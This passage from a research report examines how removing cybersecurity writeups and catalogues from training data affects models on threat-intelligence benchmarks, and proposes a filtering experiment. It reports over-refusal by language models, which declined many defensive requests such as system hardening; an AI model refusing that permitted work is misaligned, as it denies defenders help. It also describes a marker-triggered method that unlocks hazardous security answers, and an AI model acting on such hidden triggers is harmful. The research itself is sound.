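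Even counting words works well. Dixit and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in about 40,000 vulnerability descriptions from 2022 and 2023. It found the right weakness type for 67.2% of 36,325 vulnerabilities from 2024. Phi-3.5-mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, reached 70.9% after fine-tuning (further training on worked examples) with the same data. CTI-RCM therefore mostly measures whether a model has learned which phrases go with which labels, and is a poor measure of how well it understands security in general.

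That is still useful for studying filters, because those associations come from particular documents. On a sample of 2,000 vulnerabilities, Phi-3.5-mini got 25.7% right without fine-tuning and 68.8% right after two and a half hours of training on the worked examples. Formatting didn't cause the low first score, since nearly all of those answers were in the required format, although the prompt demanded the weakness type and all the severity judgements at once, with no room for reasoning. The gain supports the idea that vulnerability records matter a great deal for this task. It doesn't show how much accuracy would drop if a developer removed every CVE record, as one proposal would, because models can also learn some of the labels from the catalogue and other websites.

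CTI-RCM is more useful as a control for a filter aimed at attack detail, because such a filter should leave most vulnerability records in place and barely change the score. If the score fell sharply, the developer should check whether the filter had removed records it was supposed to keep.

The overall score could hide a loss on rare weaknesses. The word-counting classifier covered only the 100 most common types, which account for about 92% of the 2024 vulnerabilities. It scored zero by design on the other 3,023, and the fine-tuned Phi model scored only 7% on them. Rare types don't have hundreds of worked examples to learn from, so a model depends more on the catalogue for them. If CTI-RCM has a similar mix, about 80 of its 1,000 questions concern rare types. A filter that removed the catalogue but missed most of the records could then wipe out a model's knowledge of rare types while lowering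 its score by at most eight points. Evaluators should report rare types separately, and would need a larger sample of them than CTI-RCM provides.

### Wrong labels and vague labels

The official answers are less reliable than exact scoring suggests. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, compared the NVD's labels with the advisories, patches and code for 15,556 flaws in open-source software. They used a tool built from several language models, which had identified the right type in 85 of 100 hand-checked cases. The tool agreed exactly with the NVD in only 49.7% of cases, but that doesn't mean half the labels are wrong:

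| Outcome | Share of vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| The tool and the NVD chose the same type | 49.7% |
| They chose different types, both defensible | 31.4% |
| The tool was wrong and the NVD was right | 15.3% |
| The evidence contradicted the NVD's label | 3.6% |

Two members of the team then reviewed the 564 cases in the last row and confirmed 434 of them as errors.

The most common error was to label the result of a flaw instead of its cause. CVE-2026-26014 involves encryption with a random value that must never repeat under the same key. The program doesn't prevent repeats, so an attacker may be able to recover a secret key. The NVD labels this CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information, but the actual mistake is reusing the value, which is CWE-323. An unfiltered model might have learned from thousands of NVD records to answer CWE-200 in such cases. A filtered model that had learned only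 from the catalogue might answer CWE-323 and be marked wrong, and the evaluator would count a better answer as capability lost to filtering.

Vague labels cause more trouble than wrong ones. CWE arranges weaknesses in a hierarchy of broad parent types and more specific child types. For example, CWE-787 covers writing past the end of a memory buffer, and its child CWE-122 covers doing so in the heap, an area of memory. MITRE asks analysts to choose the most specific type that fits, but the NVD often uses the parent. Mosievskiy found that RoBERTa got only 24% of the CWE-787 questions right, almost entirely because it gave more specific answers. When parents and children of the official type also counted as right, the model's overall score rose from 75.6% to 86.5%.

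This looser rule could hide a real loss, because a filtered model that can identify the flaw only roughly might answer with a broad type and receive full credit. Evaluators could instead accept answers more specific than the official one but reject broader ones. They should also publish the exact score, since most earlier results use it.

They could also limit the test to weaknesses with reliable labels, but that would make the test easier. Nong and colleagues found that their tool exactly matched 89% of the NVD's labels for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page, but only 22% for use-after-free, a memory error. Descriptions of cross-site scripting usually name it, so even a program that just counts words labels nearly all of them correctly.

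Having experts check the disputed labels would be better. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) looked for errors in eight security benchmarks, including CTIBench, by flagging questions on which most models disagreed with the official answer. An automated check confirmed an error in 238 of the 998 flagged questions it examined, or 24%. The error rate across all questions is presumably much lower, because the check covered only flagged ones.

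A filtering study needs even fewer checks, because experts only need to examine the questions on which the filtered and unfiltered models differ. When the models give the same answer, correcting the label changes both scores equally and leaves the raw loss unchanged. If the models differed on 200 questions, two experts who weren't told which model gave which answer could probably check the advisories and patches in a few weeks.

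### The highest scores

Google's security model Sec-Gemini probably scores about 86% on CTI-RCM. Google has not published an exact figure, so Mosievskiy estimated it from a chart. Mosievskiy also suspects that the model looks up CWE descriptions while answering. In the newer *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2026) report a slightly higher score of 87.4% for the largest of their CyberPal 2.0 models.

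| Model | Kind | CTI-RCM score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | General | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | General | 50.0%* |
| Llama 3 70B | General | 65.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | General | 66.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | General | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | General | 72.0% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | Security | 75.3% |
| RoBERTa | Classifier for this task | 75.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | General | 80.0%* |
| Sec-Gemini | Security | about 86% |
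| CyberPal 2.0, 20B | Security | 87.4%* |

The starred scores come from Levi and colleagues and may not be strictly comparable with the others. Their unrounded figures include 49.95%, which is impossible on a single run of 1,000 questions with no partial credit. The team may have combined the newer and older sets into one test of 2,000 questions.

A perfect score would require agreeing with the NVD's mistakes, so the top models may already be close to the highest score that is useful. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 relabelled about 245,000 vulnerabilities for Mosievskiy, its labels exactly matched the NVD's 73% of the time. In a random sample of 100 disagreements, Mosievskiy judged Claude's label clearly better in 72 and the NVD's in three, though a specialist might have judged some differently. A model that matches the NVD 87% of the time has probably learned some of the NVD's labelling habits as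 well as the meaning of the weakness types.

For small research models, the lower scores matter more. Qwen3-4B gets half the CTI-RCM questions right but scored under 6% on AthenaBench's technique extraction. A developer who can only afford to train models of that size could therefore measure a loss on CTI-RCM that would not show up on the harder task. But the floor for the relative loss would be well above zero, because cross-site scripting alone makes up about 16% of the vulnerabilities that Nong and colleagues studied.

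### Predicting severity

CTI-VSP, the severity task, also uses 1,000 descriptions from 2024. The model makes the eight judgements behind the CVSS score, and a program applies the formula, so the model's arithmetic doesn't affect the result. Alam and colleagues report the mean absolute deviation (MAD), the average distance between the predicted score p and the official score s over n vulnerabilities:

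MAD = (|p₁ − s₁| + … + |pₙ − sₙ|) ÷ n

A lower MAD is better. Gemini 1.5 did best, with a MAD of 1.09 points on the ten-point scale, followed by GPT-4 with 1.31. Llama 3 8B did worst, with 1.91.

To calculate a relative loss, the evaluator needs the MAD of a program that gives every vulnerability the same typical score. Suppose that program has a MAD of 1.6, the unfiltered model 1.0 and the filtered model 1.2. The unfiltered model then beats the program by 0.6 points, and filtering removes 0.2 of those points, a relative loss of 33%.

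All five models overestimated severity more often than they underestimated it, especially the two Llama models. Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily fix this. The Phi model that Dixit and colleagues fine-tuned gave a score of 9.8 to 20% of the vulnerabilities, about twice the NVD's share. When a description omitted the details that made a flaw less serious, the model tended to give the usual score for that type of weakness. The MAD doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, although an overestimate wastes a few hours of an administrator's time while an underestimate may leave a dangerous flaw unfixed for months. Evaluators should also report the average signed error.

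Some of the eight judgements depend on details that a short description may omit. Without the word "unauthenticated" in Quayline's description, a model would have to guess whether an attacker needs a login, and would lose a full point if it guessed wrong. Alam and colleagues found that models did fairly well on whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how complex the attack is and whether a user has to take part. They did poorly on the privileges required, whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component, and the harm to confidentiality and integrity. The team suggests that the descriptions often lack the necessary detail.

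The results from Dixit and colleagues suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Their fine-tuned model was right more than 90% of the time about whether the damage spreads, and about 85% of the time about confidentiality and integrity. Before fine-tuning, it got each of the three judgements of harm right in fewer than half the cases. The descriptions must often have contained enough information for a model that had learned how NIST applies the standard. The privileges required were still the hardest to judge after fine-tuning, at 79% accuracy, probably because the descriptions often lack that information.

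A filter that removed vulnerability records should therefore reduce accuracy most on the judgements of harm and spread. It should have less effect on the judgement of privileges required, where even a well-trained model often has to guess. A single MAD would not show this difference, so evaluators should publish both models' accuracy on each of the eight judgements.

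## Comparing models trained with and without the removed text

Searches of the research literature found no published study that scored a cyber-filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one on a benchmark such as CTIBench. That comparison would directly measure how much filtering reduces a model's usefulness to threat analysts. The nearest study removed security papers but didn't test the models on analysts' work. Other teams have trained existing models on additional security text, or removed text about biology and medicine from training data. Their results can help in planning the missing experiment and, less reliably, in predicting its outcome.

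### The nearest experiment

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with 800 million parameters from scratch on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens from each of four specialised fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They trained one model on all of this text and five on filtered versions, one with none of the four fields and four with one field each. They trained each model three times with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training text.

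The team scored the models on how well they predicted unseen text from each field, and converted the result into a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training steps the unfiltered model needed to predict the text equally well ÷ all its training steps

A ratio of 0.5 on security papers would mean that the filtered model predicts them only as well as the unfiltered model did halfway through its training. On general text, the filtered models averaged 0.99, so leaving out the specialised fields barely worsened their predictions there.

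The filter's effect on the removed fields depended heavily on accurate labels. In one test, the team labelled only half the training data and treated the rest as general text, so about half the specialised text got past the filter. The filtered models then averaged 0.85 on the fields the filter was supposed to remove. A cyber filter that missed half of intrusion writeups might therefore leave most of the knowledge in place.

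Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more data for the larger ones. Filtering kept the virology text and removed text from the other three fields, including cybersecurity. Larger filtered models predicted text from the removed fields better than smaller ones did, but they fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size. The team suspects that small models mostly learn general patterns of language, which they can learn from any text, while large ones also learn what is specific to a field. There was only one run at each of the two largest sizes, but the trend suggests that tests on small models will understate how much filtering hurts a large one.

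The study provides little evidence about threat intelligence specifically. Its security text came from arXiv research papers, which rarely describe actual break-ins, and predicting the next word of a paper is a very different task from recognising Copper Heron.

### Four designs

Training matched models from scratch is the only design that directly measures how much filtering lowers performance. It gives the total effect of one filter at one model size, but it doesn't show which of the removed documents mattered. If a broad topic filter lowered attribution scores by 12 points, the developer wouldn't know whether keeping ATT&CK in the training data would have prevented most of that drop.

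A developer could measure how much each kind of text contributes by removing one kind at a time. But this can badly underestimate the value of texts that duplicate each other. If ATT&CK and the writeups both mention that Copper Heron disguises its tasks as updates, removing only one of them may not hurt the model's performance, even though removing both may hurt it a lot.

Ovadia and colleagues found something similar with the MiST models. They had a language model rewrite their security sources as paraphrases, lessons, short questions and answers, and explanations of labels such as weakness types and severity scores. They then trained models on different combinations of these. Leaving out the explanations lowered the score on CTI-RCM, the weakness-mapping task, from 74.1% to 65.8%. But a model trained on the explanations alone scored only 2.5 points higher than one trained on none of the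 rewritten text. The explanations therefore added either 8.3 points or 2.5, depending on the other text used in training. The amount of text also varied between these models, which may explain part of the difference.

Another option is to remove progressively more text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) did this with Wikipedia, using a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. A cyber version might remove writeups first, then catalogues as well, then everything about security. The drop in benchmark score at each step would show how much the newly removed text contributed once the earlier text was gone.

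All this requires many training runs, but filtering several subjects in the same runs reduces the number needed. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) did this with astronomy, Chinese and the programming language Rust, so every run provided evidence about all three. Astronomy made up 0.53% of the text, almost exactly the share that Suryanto and colleagues found for cybersecurity in FineWeb. But filtering subjects together works best when they have little in common. Writeups and ATT&CK overlap so much that the effects of removing each would be hard to separate.

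The method Roland and colleagues propose could save more training. They give a model a small detachable module for each specialised field and train the model so that most of what it learns about a field ends up in that field's module. Deleting a module then has nearly the same effect as filtering out its field, and four modules give 16 combinations from a single training run. With one module each for writeups, catalogues, vulnerability records and exploit code, a developer could try many removals without training a new model for each. Roland and colleagues warn, however, that perhaps no method can cleanly separate capabilities that overlap substantially.

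In the third design, the developer takes a filtered model and continues pretraining one copy on the removed writeups and another on an equal amount of unrelated text. The gap between the copies shows what a model can learn from writeups when it has not been trained on any before. One filtered model can be used for many such tests. However, text added at the end of training may have a stronger effect than the same text spread throughout it. The timing made little difference, at least for predicting text, when Roland and colleagues trained a model without the specialised fields and then trained copies of it on one field each. The copies did about as well as models trained on that field from the start.

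Unlearning needs the least compute of these designs because it starts from a finished model instead of pretraining a new one. But it measures the side effects of the unlearning method along with the loss of knowledge. One popular method, RMU, pushes the model's internal representation of hazardous text towards a random pattern. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) applied RMU to hazardous biology in a 14-billion-parameter model and tested it with open-ended questions. Correct answers to hazardous questions fell from 42.7% to 8.4%, and correct answers to ordinary virology questions fell from 34.3% to 24.7%. The model almost never refused, but gave wrong answers to 91% of the hazardous questions. RMU may have scrambled the model's representations more than filtering would, so the virology loss might be a poor estimate of what filtering would cause.

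The text used for unlearning may also miss much of the knowledge in the test. *SHRED* (2026) compared WMDP, a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with the texts its makers supply for unlearning. In biology, 92.9% of the correct answers shared at least one long keyword with those texts, compared with only 46.1% in cybersecurity, where many of the matches were coincidences. A model could therefore unlearn the cybersecurity texts thoroughly and still know many of the answers from elsewhere. Unlearning is probably good enough for deciding which analyst tasks to include in a proper experiment, but not for estimating the size of the loss from filtering.

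### What must stay the same

Suppose a developer trains a filtered model, finds that it scores lower, and blames the missing writeups. The model may simply have trained on fewer words. Both models should therefore process the same number of tokens, with other text filling the gap. Refilling doesn't bring much of the removed material back, as a short calculation shows. Let q be the share of documents in the supply that are writeups, and γ the share of those writeups that the filter catches. If the replacements go through the same filter, the writeups that remain, relative to their original density, are

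f = (1 − γ) ÷ (1 − qγ)

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* uses this formula with q = 0.942 for chess games that contain a check. Removing 90% of those games only reduces their density to 66% of its original value, because the data contains so few other games. Writeups make up well under 1% of web text, so removing 90% of them reduces their density to almost exactly 10% of its original value.

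The choice of replacement text matters too. O'Brien and colleagues replaced some of the biology they removed with documents that their word list had flagged but their classifier had then approved, which kept the amount of science in the training data roughly constant. In security, a similar replacement for Harrow's writeup might be an administrator's guide to the Task Scheduler. But the filtered model would then be trained on more such guides than the unfiltered one, which might improve its answers to some questions, so general text is the simpler choice.

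A further control is a model trained with the security text but without an equal amount of other text, chosen at random. If this model also loses two points on CTIBench, a two-point loss after filtering is little evidence that removing the security text lowered the score. This check is weak, though, because most web pages look nothing like a security writeup. A better control would remove randomly chosen technical reports on other subjects, such as railway accident investigations, so that both models lose the same amount of detailed, chronological writing.

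Both models have to go through the same later training, and it has to be free of security material, because even a modest amount can dramatically change a model's scores on analyst tasks, as the MiST results below show. The filter used on the pretraining data should also be run over the fine-tuning examples. Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether later training would preserve or erode the differences created in pretraining, so it is safest to score the models both before and after it.

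The developer should train each version with several seeds, using the same seeds for both, to measure how much the results vary between seeds. Roland and colleagues had only one run at 5 billion parameters, so they couldn't measure this variation when their modular model did unexpectedly well on the field it had kept. They attribute the result to the training settings.

Small models also need a more sensitive score than accuracy. Suppose a test asks which of four groups robbed Harrow. The unfiltered model gives Copper Heron a probability of 24% and the filtered one gives it 6%, but both prefer another group. Both answers are wrong, so accuracy shows no loss. The log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability a model gives to the right answer, does show one. Its average over n questions, with the sign reversed so that higher is worse, is the task loss:

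task loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

For the question about Harrow, filtering raises this by ln(0.24 ÷ 0.06), or about 1.4.

A model trained on little security text may assign a low probability to every hacker group's name, including the wrong answers. Evaluators should therefore also report the margin, which is the log-likelihood of the right answer minus the average for the wrong ones. If filtering had only made the names unfamiliar, the log-likelihoods of all four answers would fall by similar amounts and the margin would hardly change.

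### What models gain from added security text

Evidence from adding text is much easier to find. MiST is the most useful case because Ovadia and colleagues trained two versions that differed only in whether they had a middle stage, called mid-training. Both started from Qwen3-8B-Base and finished with the same fine-tuning. Mid-training used about 976 million tokens, 96% of them rewritten security material. The version with mid-training scored 15.7 points higher on AthenaBench's technique extraction, 7.1 on CTI-RCM, 4.8 on CTI-MCQ and 1.8 on AthenaBench's attribution task.

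Other teams have published finished models without an equally clean comparison. Suryanto and colleagues trained RedSage on their curated sources and about 11.7 billion tokens of filtered web text, which included some general text to stop the model forgetting other subjects. The Primus models are named after a collection released by the security company Trend Micro. According to *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026), the collection combines hand-picked documents from MITRE, Wikipedia, security vendors and threat intelligence experts with security pages selected from FineWeb. The table gives scores from Ovadia and colleagues' tests. The row for MiST without mid-training is calculated from the published gains.

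| Model | Starting model | CTI-MCQ | CTI-RCM | Technique extraction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, as released | Qwen3 | 58.2% | 53.5% | 9.4% | 15.0% |
| RedSage-8B | Qwen3 | 62.0% | 73.2% | 51.6% | 22.8% |
| MiST-8B, fine-tuning only | Qwen3 | 74.1% | 67.0% | 44.5% | 22.0% |
| MiST-8B, mid-training and fine-tuning | Qwen3 | 78.9% | 74.1% | 60.2% | 23.8% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1 | 58.2% | 67.9% | 37.3% | 26.4% |
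| Primus-8B | Llama 3.1 | 54.7% | 67.2% | 30.6% | 21.4% |

Filtering could lower technique extraction scores by more than the 15.7 points gained in MiST. Qwen3 had already trained on an enormous amount of general text, surely including ATT&CK entries and many writeups, and mid-training added to that knowledge. A filtered model would lack that knowledge, and a model probably learns more from the first thousand writeups than from the next thousand.

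The loss from filtering could also be smaller than MiST's gain, because a filter removes raw text and part of that gain came from improvements that raw text lacks. Ovadia and colleagues trained MiST on sources rewritten to be easier to learn from, and the form of the text seems to matter. When they trained the same base model on 2.4 billion tokens of raw security text, more than twice as much as MiST's data, it did worse than MiST on nearly every benchmark.

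Another problem is that both versions of MiST were fine-tuned on data in which security conversations made up 22.7% of the tokens. The version without mid-training scored 44.5% on technique extraction, compared with 9.4% for the standard Qwen3-8B, so most of MiST's improvement on that task appeared without mid-training. These two models also differ in their general fine-tuning, so not all of the 35-point gap comes from security text.

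Mid-training raised the score on KCV, a true-or-false test about vulnerability descriptions, by 8.8 points. But fine-tuning alone had left that score about eight points below the standard Qwen3-8B's, and adding mid-training only brought it back to roughly the same level. The 8.8-point gain therefore does not by itself show that the task needs a great deal of security knowledge.

These experiments also can't show how much of the gain came from intrusion writeups. Vulnerability records made up 37% of the tokens in MiST's original sources, and security reports only 13%. The scarcity of reports may be one reason attribution improved so little, by fewer than two correct answers on a 100-item test. RedSage was trained on far more text than MiST, but with all kinds mixed together. These results can't substitute for a filtering experiment, but they suggest that security text strongly affects performance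 on technique extraction and weakness mapping, so both tasks are worth including in one.

### What models lose when text is removed from other fields

The experiments that actually removed text from the training data are in biology and medicine. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens, with a larger share of instructive and specialised text in a final phase of 50 billion. A filter that used only a word list removed 8.4% of the documents from the main phase and 9.4% from the final phase. Adding a classifier in the final phase reduced the share removed there to 5.0%. The team chose the amount of training so that the unfiltered model would reach 50% on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing earns 25%. A threat intelligence experiment should do the same, because filtering can't measurably lower a score that is already at chance. Roland and colleagues report that the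 removal held up against attempts to elicit the missing knowledge from the filtered models.

A filter that lowers accuracy only modestly can still remove a fair part of what a model knows. In *Enhancing Model Safety Through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Anthropic filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of that knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The drop was 2.9 points, but the unfiltered model had scored only 8.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing, so filtering removed a third of its advantage over chance. Roland and colleagues call this result highly effective, which seems generous given that two thirds of the measurable knowledge remained.

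In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) give the clearest evidence of damage to a neighbouring subject. They ranked documents from an educational web collection by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones, which held 20% of the tokens. They mainly studied a method that adds active suppression to filtering, but they also trained models with filtering alone. They measured task loss, because accuracy can stay near chance in small models. The table shows how much the loss rose at about 1 billion parameters, compared with an unfiltered model.

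| Method | Medicine | Biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning with RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 |

Filtering documents did about a third as much damage to biology as to medicine, and almost none to general knowledge. The proportion was similar in the three smaller models, between 24% and 35%. Filtering also slightly improved the prediction of ordinary web text, by 0.02 or 0.03 at every size, probably because general text replaced the medical text, so the filtered models were trained on more of it.

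Token filtering, Rathi and Radford's method, raised medical loss by 3.04 and biology loss by 1.01. Both increases were more than twice those from document filtering, and the biology increase was still a third of the medical one. This doesn't contradict their finding that token filtering does less collateral damage, because they compared the methods at equal medical loss. A document filter strong enough to match the 3.04 increase might well have raised biology loss by more than 1.01. In the last row, unlearning more than doubled the biology loss of a model already trained without the medical documents, which makes it a doubtful stand-in for filtering.

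### Whether defence is to offence as biology is to medicine

If the pattern in DETER carried over to security, a filter aimed at attacks would reduce a model's defensive ability about a third as much as its offensive ability. As in DETER, the two subjects share vocabulary, and a developer wants to keep one and remove the other. However, there are reasons to expect a larger defensive loss in security.

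Understanding threat intelligence mostly depends on knowing about attacks. Harrow's detection rule, for example, makes sense only to somebody who knows what the attackers did, and much of that knowledge comes from text that a filter would remove. Biology doesn't depend on medicine in this way, since a student can learn how cells divide without reading about chemotherapy. A closer medical comparison might be to remove all descriptions of diseases and then test the model on diagnosis.

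The loss in performance would also differ between tasks. Attribution looks more like medicine in the DETER experiment, severity scoring may be more like biology, and advice on configuring a firewall is closer to general knowledge.

Security text also seems harder to separate by its wording. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 real requests from a student competition in defending computer networks. Language models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request containing words an attacker would use as a neutral request with the same meaning. They refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis and 43.8% of requests for help in hardening a system, a clearly defensive task. These results concern refusal rather than knowledge, but a filter that judged documents by vocabulary could easily make the same mistake.

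The smaller amount of text removed suggests that a cyber filter would weaken a model less than a medical one. Glarou and Jaggi removed a fifth of all tokens to filter out medicine, and must have removed much of biology too. Security text makes up only about half a percent of FineWeb. A filter for intrusion writeups would remove even less, and would leave most of what a defender learns from manuals and standards. Cyber knowledge may also be more scattered than medical knowledge, which would fit the poor match between WMDP's cyber questions and the texts meant to cover them. If so, a filter would remove less of it, leaving more for both attackers and defenders to use.

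We would have to run the experiment to know which of these considerations is stronger. One third is a reasonable starting guess for tasks like severity scoring but is probably too low for attribution.

### Marking dangerous text without removing it

Lee and colleagues trained a model on hazardous security text and then tested its ordinary security knowledge, but they did not remove the text. They continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5-14B with a special marker in front of each hazardous sentence. They then trained the model to give hazardous answers when the marker was present and to refuse the same questions when it was absent. Users of the finished service never receive the marker, so the model should refuse their hazardous questions.

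To find hazardous sentences, the team compared each sentence with two groups of examples. One group contained practical terms such as processor instructions, attack tools and CVE identifiers, and the other contained conceptual or defensive discussion. The team added the marker to sentences closer to the practical group, which made up 34.9% of all sentences in the hazardous documents. This rule would treat much of Harrow's file as hazardous, including the CVE record.

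For cybersecurity, Lee and colleagues had to change the training recipe they had used in biology. They added 4,173 benign security documents to the continued pretraining and almost 3,000 benign security questions to the fine-tuning. They explained that benign and hazardous knowledge are closer together in security, so the model would otherwise refuse too much. This change is some of the best available evidence that the two kinds of knowledge are harder to separate in security than in biology.

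The team tested benign knowledge with the computer security questions from MMLU, a general test for language models. At the levels of hazardous accuracy that the marking method reached, it kept more benign accuracy than unlearning and refusal training did. The paper shows these scores only in a plot. Its cyber experiment includes no filtered model, so it can't show whether marking leaves a model more useful to defenders than filtering would. Marking also doesn't protect models whose weights anyone can download, because the hazardous knowledge is still in them.

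### A protocol for intrusion writeups

The following plan would measure what a model loses when its training data contains no intrusion writeups. It uses 1-billion-parameter models, each trained on 20 billion tokens, which is close to the proportions Glarou and Jaggi used. It repeats the main comparison at 4 billion parameters.

Writeups are too rare on the web for such a small model to learn much from them, so the unfiltered training data should contain about 40 million tokens of them. That is 0.2% of the data, similar to the share of each specialised field in the experiment by Roland and colleagues, and roughly 16,000 writeups at the average length of the reports in MiST's sources. Collecting that many would take some effort, since Ovadia and colleagues had only about 3,500. The results will apply to a model trained on this many writeups, and a commercial model may have been trained on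 far more.

The team then has to find all other writeups in the training data. A word list and a classifier could do most of this filtering, as they did for O'Brien and colleagues. News stories that retell a break-in should count as writeups, while ATT&CK entries should count as catalogues even though they contain one-line summaries of attacks. People should check a sample of the documents that the filter kept to estimate how many writeups it missed. The team also has to remove the documents that the test questions are based on from every version of the training data.

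There are five versions of the training data, all with the same number of tokens:

| Version | Writeups | Catalogues | Runs at 1 billion parameters | Runs at 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Unfiltered | Kept | Kept | 3 | 2 |
| B. No writeups | Removed | Kept | 3 | 2 |
| C. No catalogues | Kept | Removed | 3 | 0 |
| D. Neither | Removed | Removed | 3 | 0 |
| E. Other technical reports removed | Kept | Kept | 3 | 0 |

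General text replaces the removed text in every version. Version E omits 40 million tokens of randomly chosen technical reports on subjects other than security. Each version has three runs, and the same three seeds are used for every version.

This makes 19 full training runs. The computing power a run needs grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model four times as large, trained on four times as much text, needs about 16 times as much. The four large runs together would need more than four times the computing power of the 15 small ones. A team with little money could leave them out, but it couldn't then tell whether the loss grows with model size. The large models would also need 160 million tokens of writeups to keep the same proportion, which probably means training them on each writeup four times.

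Six short runs would test whether training on the removed writeups is enough to restore the skill. The team would make two copies of each small version B model, then continue training one on the removed writeups mixed with general text and the other on general text alone.

The models can be scored straight after pretraining, by task loss and margin, so no fine-tuning needs to come between the filter and the result. The tests should cover:

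- questions about habits that recur in several writeups but don't appear in ATT&CK
- attribution, with a choice of four groups from the same country
- technique extraction, with and without a list of techniques
- CTI-RCM, which should barely change if the filter has left vulnerability records alone
- reading questions about railway accidents, which should not change at all
- WMDP's cyber questions, as a rough measure of what attackers lose

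The last of these is a weak substitute for testing whether a model can break into practice machines, but a model with 1 billion parameters would almost always fail that test.

The main result is the difference between A and B. The difference between C and D measures the effect of removing the same writeups when the training data has no catalogues. Suppose that task loss on attribution rises by 0.1 from A to B but by 0.6 from C to D. The catalogues would then supply most of what the writeups teach, and a developer who wanted to remove writeups would have a good reason to keep ATT&CK. If the loss rises by 0.6 in both cases, keeping ATT&CK won't make up for the missing writeups on attribution questions, such as whether Copper Heron is active again.

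## Scoring the comparison and judging whether a difference is real

Suppose a team finds that a model trained without intrusion writeups scores five points lower on a threat intelligence test than the unfiltered model. The filtered model may lack a skill that the other learned. But the scoring program may also have parsed its answers incorrectly, the unfiltered model may have memorized the test, one model may have refused more questions, or the gap may be due to chance. The team can check for each of these.

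### An audit of eight security benchmarks

In a September 2026 audit, Berriche and colleagues ran ten models on 48,662 questions from 23 tasks in eight security benchmarks, including CTIBench and AthenaBench. They treat a score as the result of five stages: choosing the questions and official answers, writing the prompt, generating the response, extracting and marking the answer, and combining the marks. They identified 15 recurring faults in these stages. CTIBench had eight, more than any other benchmark, and AthenaBench had six.

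A single setting could change a model's score by more than 80 points. The released settings for RedSage-Bench, the test that accompanies the RedSage model, stop a response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, and its reasoning contains line breaks, so it never reached an answer and scored 0%. When allowed to finish, it scored 85.9%. SecEval, a multiple-choice test, allows five tokens per answer, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16. The scoring program searched the error messages for the letters A to D, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

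The most extreme case was in CTI-RCM, the weakness-mapping task. CTIBench's released program leaves out of the score any response in which it can't find a CWE identifier. Google's Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to the 1,000 questions, and one of its other responses was a single number repeated over and over. Both answers were right, so the program reported a score of 100%, but the score across all 1,000 questions was 0.2%. With a prompt and settings that suited it, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

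Berriche and colleagues then built a standard harness, a program that runs every benchmark with settings as similar as the tasks allow. Nine of the ten models, all but GPT-5.4, moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. On AthenaBench, Gemma-4 rose seven places and OpenAI's small open model, GPT-OSS, fell five. The team doesn't claim its settings are the only right ones. It had to choose many of them itself because the benchmarks' documentation was missing or contradicted the released code for 44 of the 72 settings it examined.

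### Which faults cancel between two matched models

These results make it risky to compare a filtered model's score with a number from another paper. Comparing siblings, two models that differ only in the removed text, is safer because both can go through the same pipeline. But a shared pipeline cancels only the faults that affect both models equally. The table lists the faults that matter most for threat intelligence tasks, with effects taken from the audit and a prediction in the last column.

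| Fault | Effect on threat intelligence tasks | Does it cancel between siblings? |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite scales | CTIBench reports severity error, where lower is better, and AthenaBench a percentage, where higher is better. Ranks differ by up to five places. | Yes |
| Wrong official answers | Checks confirmed errors in some disputed labels. | Yes, if both models give the same answer |
| Credit for related attackers | Adds up to 30 points on CTI-TAA. | Only if both models name related groups equally often |
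| Style of prompt | Changes AthenaBench's technique extraction score by up to 40 points. | Only if the style helps both models equally |
| Rule for finding the answer | Two rules disagree on 30% of CTIBench severity answers where at least one finds an answer. | Only if both models lay out their answers alike |
| Leaving out unreadable answers | Turns 0.2% into 100% on CTI-RCM. | Only if both models give equally many, on equally hard questions |

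A filtered model may well format its answers differently. If it has rarely seen a CWE identifier, it may describe the weakness in words and omit the number. Suppose, using invented figures, that the unfiltered model gives 1,000 readable answers on CTI-RCM, of which 700 are right, and the filtered model gives 800, of which 600 are right. CTIBench's released program, which scores only readable answers, would report 70% and 75%, as if filtering had helped. Scoring all 1,000 questions gives 70% and 60%, a loss of 10 points. If a person then read the other 200 responses and found the right weakness described in 60 of them, the loss in understanding would be only four points.

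A fault shared by both models can also hide the loss from filtering. If both stop at the first line break and score zero, the gap between them is zero no matter how much the filter removed. Evaluators should count every question, publish each model's share of unreadable answers, and keep the raw responses so that others can rescore them under a different rule.

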